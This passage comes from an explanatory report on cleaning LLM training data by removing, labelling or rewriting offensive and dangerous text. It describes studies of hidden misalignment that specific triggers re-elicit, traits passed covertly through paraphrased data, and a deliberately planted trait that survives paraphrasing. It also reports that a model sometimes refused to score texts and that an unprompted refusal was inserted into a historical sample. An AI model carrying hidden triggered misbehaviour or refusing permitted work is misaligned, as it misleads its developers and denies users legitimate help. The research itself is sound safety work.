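where k measures how well the change carries over once the instruction is gone. Suppose the untrained model's harassment score is 0.05 normally and 0.30 when someone asks it to be mean. Training on the Reddit replies without an instruction would raise the normal score by 0.31, to 0.36. With the instruction, the model only has to go from 0.30 to 0.36, so even if k is 1, the normal score rises by just 0.06. This also explains why strongly worded instructions worked best. A good instruction has to bring out the bad trait without also bringing out the skill the developer wants to teach, or the model won't learn that skill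 either.

### Hidden misbehaviour

Framing can hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. When Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the code framed as teaching material, almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they presented the same questions as a request for class materials, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3 per cent.

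Inoculated models have the same weakness. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the evil-assistant instruction gave misaligned answers to some prompts that only asked for truthfulness. An instruction with the opposite meaning can also bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers produce internal activity similar to the training instruction's, and that this similarity predicts them better than wording alone. A developer therefore can't find all of them by reading prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes bringing out the unwanted trait with small sets of added weights instead of an instruction.

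For the Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues tried the most obvious trigger, which was to ask the inoculated model for a mean reply. It was less abusive than a model trained without inoculation. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has started using inoculation to train Claude, after it reduced misalignment in a realistic training setup by 75 to 90 per cent.

Incomplete rewriting could also cause hidden misbehaviour, since a classifier always misses some offensive examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A developer who rewrites most of a dataset should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the kinds of text the classifier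 is most likely to have missed.

### What a rewriter can pass on

Fine-tuning on rewritten text can also give a model traits that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told one model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way.

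Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases can do this too. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They instructed it to paraphrase faithfully and told it that its own views were irrelevant. A second model discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less for fidelity, and a word filter removed any that mentioned the animal. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases by a model with no favourite animal.

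The preference was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. It was only two or three points higher for elephants and wolves, and the difference for owls could have been chance. The results for dolphins and eagles were similar (18.1 and 12.8 points) even when the sentences insulted the animal, as in "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Training on neutral paraphrases of the insulting sentences had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result.

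This is an extreme case because the teacher was instructed to think about the animal all the time and fill its answers with love for it, and the student was trained on the paraphrases for ten epochs. No human checked the paraphrases for fidelity, so some subtle hints may have survived. But the teacher's task was very similar to detoxifying text by rewriting it, and the fidelity filter was stricter than most developers would use.

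Other studies have had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a love of tigers passed through paraphrased instructions in Llama 3.1, and traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found clear transfer through number sequences in only one of four models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a deliberately planted trait survived even when another model paraphrased every training example. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't reliably remove hidden traits, and it may add one.

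Inoculation can block the transfer if the developer knows what to look for. Tan and colleagues reproduced the owl experiment with GPT-4.1, whose preference for owls rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. An instruction about loving owls, added during training, prevented the increase. An instruction about hating owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not. This suggests that the student had learned to say "owl" more often rather than to like owls.

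Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students that share a base model, and results for different models are mixed. A rewriter from another model family is therefore probably safer, though the planted trait shows that using one does not guarantee safety. The developer should also test the rewriter for prejudice and other unwanted traits, because inspecting its output may not reveal them.

Halloran and Bhatt used a Llama-based rewriter that its makers had altered so that it would not refuse requests. This avoids the refusals that Yu and colleagues ran into, but it might make models fine-tuned on the rewritten text more willing to comply too. After the attack without a trigger and open-book rewriting, compliance with harmful requests was 23 and 31 points higher than before fine-tuning in the two Llama models, and only 4 and 14 points higher in the two Qwen models. This is weak evidence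 of such an effect, because the Llama models also started out much safer and so had more room to get worse.

When a model rewrites its own training data, the rewriter and the student share the same base model. If the rewriter uses its normal instructions, it has no new trait to pass on. But the teachers in the paraphrase experiment differed from their students only in their instructions, so a rewriter told to act as a strict safety auditor might pass some of that caution on to the student. Researchers could test this by having one model paraphrase the same harmless sentences with and without the auditor instruction, fine-tuning a copy on each set, and comparing how often the copies refuse ordinary requests.

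## When should text be removed, labelled, kept or rewritten?

Arnett and colleagues' sorting rule is a useful starting point because it combines keeping, labelling and rewriting. They designed it for Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed and copyright-free text that includes many old books and newspapers.

### A rule for old books and newspapers

A small classifier called Celadon assigns the points, up to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A text gets 3 points if, for example, it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. Swear words alone don't count, because the points measure prejudice rather than rudeness.

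| Points | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer in total, with no category above 2 | Keep the text as it is |
| 4 to 6 in total, or 3 from a single category | Keep the text and add a content warning written by Llama 3.1 |
| 7 or more in total | Have Llama 3.1 rewrite the text |

No category can contribute more than 3 points, so a text needs points in at least three categories to reach 7. An article that demands violence against one race but attacks no other group scores at most 6, so the rule leaves its wording unchanged. The rule would probably also leave the post about the 14 bus unchanged, because its insults aren't aimed at a social group. According to Hugging Face's *Detoxifying the Commons*, a post introducing the dataset, only about 1 per cent of the data needed rewriting.

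One document that Arnett and colleagues scored by hand is a newspaper item from around 1889. It reports that John Mercer Langston, a Black candidate for Congress in Virginia, accuses a rival Republican faction of stealing his votes. The writer uses a slur and is sure that Langston will never get the seat. The annotators gave the item 3 points for race and none for anything else, so it should get a content warning.

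Another item, from the 1890s, describes four drunken Native American men who start a fight in a grocery store in Washington state. The next table applies the rule to the item's scores from people and two language models. The scorers rated race and origin separately, and the total here uses the higher of the two.

| Scorer | Race | Origin | Violence | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
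| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Add a warning |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Add a warning |

If race and origin counted separately, Llama's total would be 8 and the item would need rewriting. Arnett and colleagues chose Llama to label their training data because its scores generally matched their own well, but the treatment of this item depends on which scores are used.

### Why keep historical text?

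Arnett and colleagues set high thresholds because there is much less digitised text from the 18th and 19th centuries than from the web, where a developer can delete everything offensive and still have enough left. They also expected both Llama and Celadon to overestimate toxicity. Classifiers built for web comments do even worse on old documents. One they tested gave a passage from the Bible a toxicity score of 0.99. It gave 0.97 to a French text about an inscription on a church bell, perhaps because the text was full of capital letters and scanning errors.

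Old documents are also evidence of what people wrote at the time, and rewriting them can falsify that evidence. Arnett and colleagues print rewrites of the Langston item and of an article about work in the American South. They prompt the rewriter to "mask the problematic nature" of a text while staying as close as possible to its style and content.

| Original | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's supporters "stole votes" from Langston | They "mishandled votes" | An accusation of fraud becomes one of carelessness |
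| The government is good at "disposing of" Black men, in a way that pleases white Republicans | It is good at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders" | An accusation becomes praise |
| Black people do all the manual work in the South | "Laborers" do it | Race disappears |
| White people refuse manual work even when they are poor | "Wealthy landowners" refuse it even when they are poor | The sentence contradicts itself |
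| Some refuse out of "pure cussedness" (garbled in the scan) | "Pure laziness" | Stubbornness becomes laziness |

These changes affect the historical facts. The House of Representatives decided in Langston's favour in 1890, so the charge of fraud was serious. The article about work attacks white Southerners for living off Black labour, and the rewrite turns this into a complaint about class. Neither text should have reached the rewriter, according to the annotators' scores. The article scored only 2 points because the annotators noticed that it criticises the system it describes.

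*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) suggests using its collection to train models only on text from before a certain date. Modernised wording is a particular problem for such models. A content warning avoids this because it leaves the original wording in place.

### Has anyone trained a model on the result?

Langlais and colleagues trained two models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on Common Corpus. They tested the models on grammar, story endings and everyday reasoning in many languages, but reported no toxicity test.

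It is also unclear how much rewritten text the models saw. Langlais and colleagues write that they used Celadon to "filter" harmful content. The AI Alliance, a group that supports the project, says extremely harmful content was "removed or transformed via synthetic rewriting". Another announcement, Hugging Face's *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset*, mentions only removal.

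Pleias, the company behind the corpus, claims that its models have the "lowest results on the toxicity benchmark" (quoted on the blog Thought Shrapnel, 2024). Even if this is right, the rewriting may have contributed little. The models learned mostly from books, official documents and scientific papers instead of web pages, and those sources contain less casual abuse. To measure the effect of the rule, Pleias would have to train a second model on the same documents without warnings or rewrites. The post on Hugging Face gives no evidence that the procedure reduces harmful behaviour and leaves that to future work.

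### Labelling every sentence

A content warning is a label written in prose. Developers can also use a simple marker that the model learns to associate with offensive text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early version of this, called conditional training. They split 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile into sentences, scored each sentence with Detoxify, and put a marker cᵢ in front of each sentence xᵢ:

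cᵢ = "good" if the toxicity of xᵢ is at or below a threshold, and "bad" otherwise

The model trains on the whole sequence c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂ and so on, so it learns how text continues after each marker. To get harmless output, the developer starts every new text with the "good" marker.

The model trained with markers produced output with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without them. Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, discarding the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Conditional training produced less toxic output than filtering. They used similarity to GPT-3's predictions as a rough measure of general ability, and conditional training also scored better than filtering on this measure. Adding the markers only in a later fine-tuning stage worked much less well.

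The study used models with only 124 million parameters, used Detoxify both to assign the markers and to score the output, and didn't test rewriting. But the result fits later work on larger models, such as the harmfulness tags in *Safety Pretraining* and the finding that a model trained on some 4chan text was easier to steer away from abuse. According to Arnett and colleagues, Google also added markers based on Perspective scores to part of the training data for PaLM 2, its main commercial language model in 2023.

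Text can be labelled with its web address, without using a toxicity classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each page's web address placed before its text. Starting a new text with the address of English Wikipedia made the output less toxic. This also worked on a model trained without addresses, but less well. The method doesn't require anyone to decide which sentences are offensive, but the model learns only which sites tend to be polite.

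Labelling preserves facts, dialect and historical wording. But like SafeBeam, it works only while the developer controls how people use the model, because anyone who downloads the model can start a text with the "bad" marker. Rewriting makes more sense for models that anyone can download, as long as the exact wording of the original doesn't matter. Labels also don't correct a classifier's mistakes. If Detoxify marks harmless sentences in African-American English as bad, the model still learns the dialect, but it also learns to avoid the dialect when it is supposed to be polite.

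### Removing dangerous information

The experiment with invented drugs showed that faithful rewriting is unsuitable when the information itself is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* tests removal instead. The researchers removed documents that might teach a model about biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of specialised words, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The resulting model did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, the model still did worse on the subject than an unfiltered model. However, it could use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, so filtering doesn't prevent misuse of a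 model that can search the web.

The researchers also tried unfaithful rewriting, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet put errors into the dangerous documents, in one version subtly enough that only an expert would notice. They added the results to the later part of training. This was no better than removal alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biology questions after seeing the false documents. The researchers suspect these documents still taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess well on multiple-choice tests.

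One document can be both abusive and dangerous. If a forum post insults a politician and gives the politician's home address, a rewriter told to keep every fact would keep the address. A developer should therefore check for dangerous or private information before sending text to a rewriter.

### How much does rewriting cost?

A model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. Training takes about six operations per parameter, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each one. If the rewriter is as large as the new model, rewriting every token therefore takes 2/6, or a third, of the computation used for training. Jiang and colleagues give the same fraction as their worst case.

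This leaves out the cost of reading the original, which takes another two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the rewriter has R parameters, the new model has N, the corpus has T tokens, and the rewriter handles a share f of them. If the rewrites are as long as the originals, the cost relative to training is

(f · 2R · 2T) / (6 · N · T) = (2/3) · f · R/N

If the rewriter is as large as the new model and rewrites everything, the result is two thirds instead of one third. A classifier with C parameters that reads the whole corpus to choose what to rewrite adds C/(3N). The table applies these formulas to a new model with 70 billion parameters and a small classifier with 140 million, like Celadon.

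| Method | Rewriting | Choosing what to rewrite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion rewriter, all text | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 8-billion rewriter, all text | 7.6% | 0 | 7.6% |
| 70-billion rewriter, worst 5% of text, small classifier | 3.3% | 0.07% | 3.4% |
| 8-billion rewriter, worst 5% of text, 8-billion scorer | 0.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 8-billion rewriter, worst 5% of text, small classifier | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

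Rewriting the worst 5 per cent of text with a small model takes little compute, but only if the developer doesn't use a large model to find that text. Arnett and colleagues found that, on one graphics processor, Llama took 205 minutes to score 100,000 texts and the smaller Celadon took 5. At those rates, scoring a billion texts would take about 34,000 hours with Llama and 830 with Celadon.

Rewriting probably takes somewhat more hardware time than the table suggests, because a model writes its output one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than training does. Generating 18 versions of each text, as Shao and colleagues did, would raise the 0.4 per cent to 3.6 per cent. Preparing the data for a small new model can take more compute than training the model. A scorer with seven billion parameters, like the one Maini and colleagues used, needs about 1.4 times as many operations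 to read a corpus as a model with 1.7 billion parameters needs to train on it. But Jiang and colleagues point out that a developer needs to refine the dataset only once and can then train many models on it.

A classifier that uses less computing power also makes more mistakes. Celadon gave no points to 21 per cent of the test texts to which Llama gave 3 points for racism, so these texts might never reach the rewriter. *Deep Ignorance* used two steps to handle a similar trade-off in another of its filters. A word list cleared about 91 per cent of the documents using almost no computing power, and a classifier read only the rest. Both steps together took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. Word lists work well for technical terms, but a list of rude words would miss prejudice expressed politely.

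### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers now disclose little about how they filter offensive text. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, cites recent reports in which Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. In those reports, no developer explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. A developer could therefore be rewriting text on a large scale without outsiders knowing.

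*Apertus* (2025), from a Swiss project, gives the most detailed account. It describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. The developers built a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, removed the 5 per cent of web documents that scored highest in each language, and rewrote nothing. They didn't apply this filter to code, mathematics or two collections of educational web pages, which they considered clean enough already.

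Because the share is fixed, a language with very little abuse online loses proportionally as much text as one with a lot. The classifiers may also flag the wrong texts. The Apertus developers trained them mainly on the labels that Arnett and colleagues had made for historical documents, and counted any text with at least 1 point as toxic, although the original rule leaves a text with 1 point unchanged. Most of those points are for violence, and Llama tended to give them to any description of a violent event. In the data used to train Celadon, 36 per cent of the texts had points for violence, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for each of the other categories. A classifier trained on the same labels might therefore remove a news report about a war and keep a sneering comment about immigrants. Langlais and colleagues also warn that Celadon may not work on web pages without adaptation.

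### Who decides what is offensive?

Removing, labelling and rewriting text all depend on somebody's judgement of what is offensive. For Common Corpus, a few annotators scored about 15 newspaper excerpts, and Arnett and colleagues adjusted Llama's instructions until its scores resembled the annotators'. Llama then labelled two million texts in nine languages. The researchers couldn't afford to have people check these labels.

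The annotators' scores are not always consistent. They gave one point to a report that tramps had robbed a farmer, because it might encourage prejudice against homeless people, but none to an article that describes tramps as "men who do not hesitate at murder". The explanations for three items, including that article, criticise the word "Chinaman", which appears in none of the three. A column advising women to stay slim by skipping rope got 3 points for sexism, as many as the Langston item got for racism. Many readers would agree that the column is sexist, but fewer would want a warning on it.

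The scores also depend on the model. Claude 3 Haiku tended to give higher scores than the annotators and sometimes refused to score a text, while GPT-3.5 tended to give lower ones. Switching models would therefore change which documents the rule rewrites, even if the developer didn't intend to make it stricter or more lenient.

More annotators would reduce the careless errors, but not the real disagreements. People from the groups that a text describes may judge it differently from a researcher in Paris, and people in the same group also disagree. A developer can at least publish the scores, the threshold and the original text, as Arnett and colleagues did with their labelled dataset, so that others can apply a different standard. Applying a different standard is much harder if the developer has deleted or overwritten the originals.

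### Does one rewriter impose one voice?

A single model that rewrites millions of texts may make them all sound alike. This is a particular worry for old documents, which Langlais and colleagues value partly because they can teach a model more varied and creative styles, whereas text written by language models is often generic. In the rewritten article about the South, "drones" became "non-contributors", which sounds like a modern report rather than an angry journalist.

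Even a model that is supposed to correct only scanning errors can add its own words to a text. One sample in the dataset is a violent oath, supposedly sworn by Jesuits. Near the end, it breaks off with "I can't fulfill that request" and an offer to help with something else. These words most likely came from the Llama-based model that cleaned up the scans. A language model trained on this sample would learn that old religious texts sometimes end in a refusal.

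The rewritten 4chan messages were about as varied as the originals when Jiang and colleagues measured overlap in two-word sequences. But that overlap mostly reflects what people write about, so it could stay the same even if rewriting made angry, sarcastic and badly educated writers all sound like the same courteous assistant.

The more text a developer rewrites, the more the rewriting model's style will affect the new model. If rewrites make up 1 per cent of the corpus, the effect will be very small. In *Safety Pretraining*, they made up as much as a sixth of the training data, which is enough to matter. A developer who needs to rewrite that much could divide the work among models from different companies, or have the rewriter change only the offensive phrases and copy the rest exactly. The developer could also put a marker in front of every rewrite, so that the new model learns the rewriter's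 style as one style among many.
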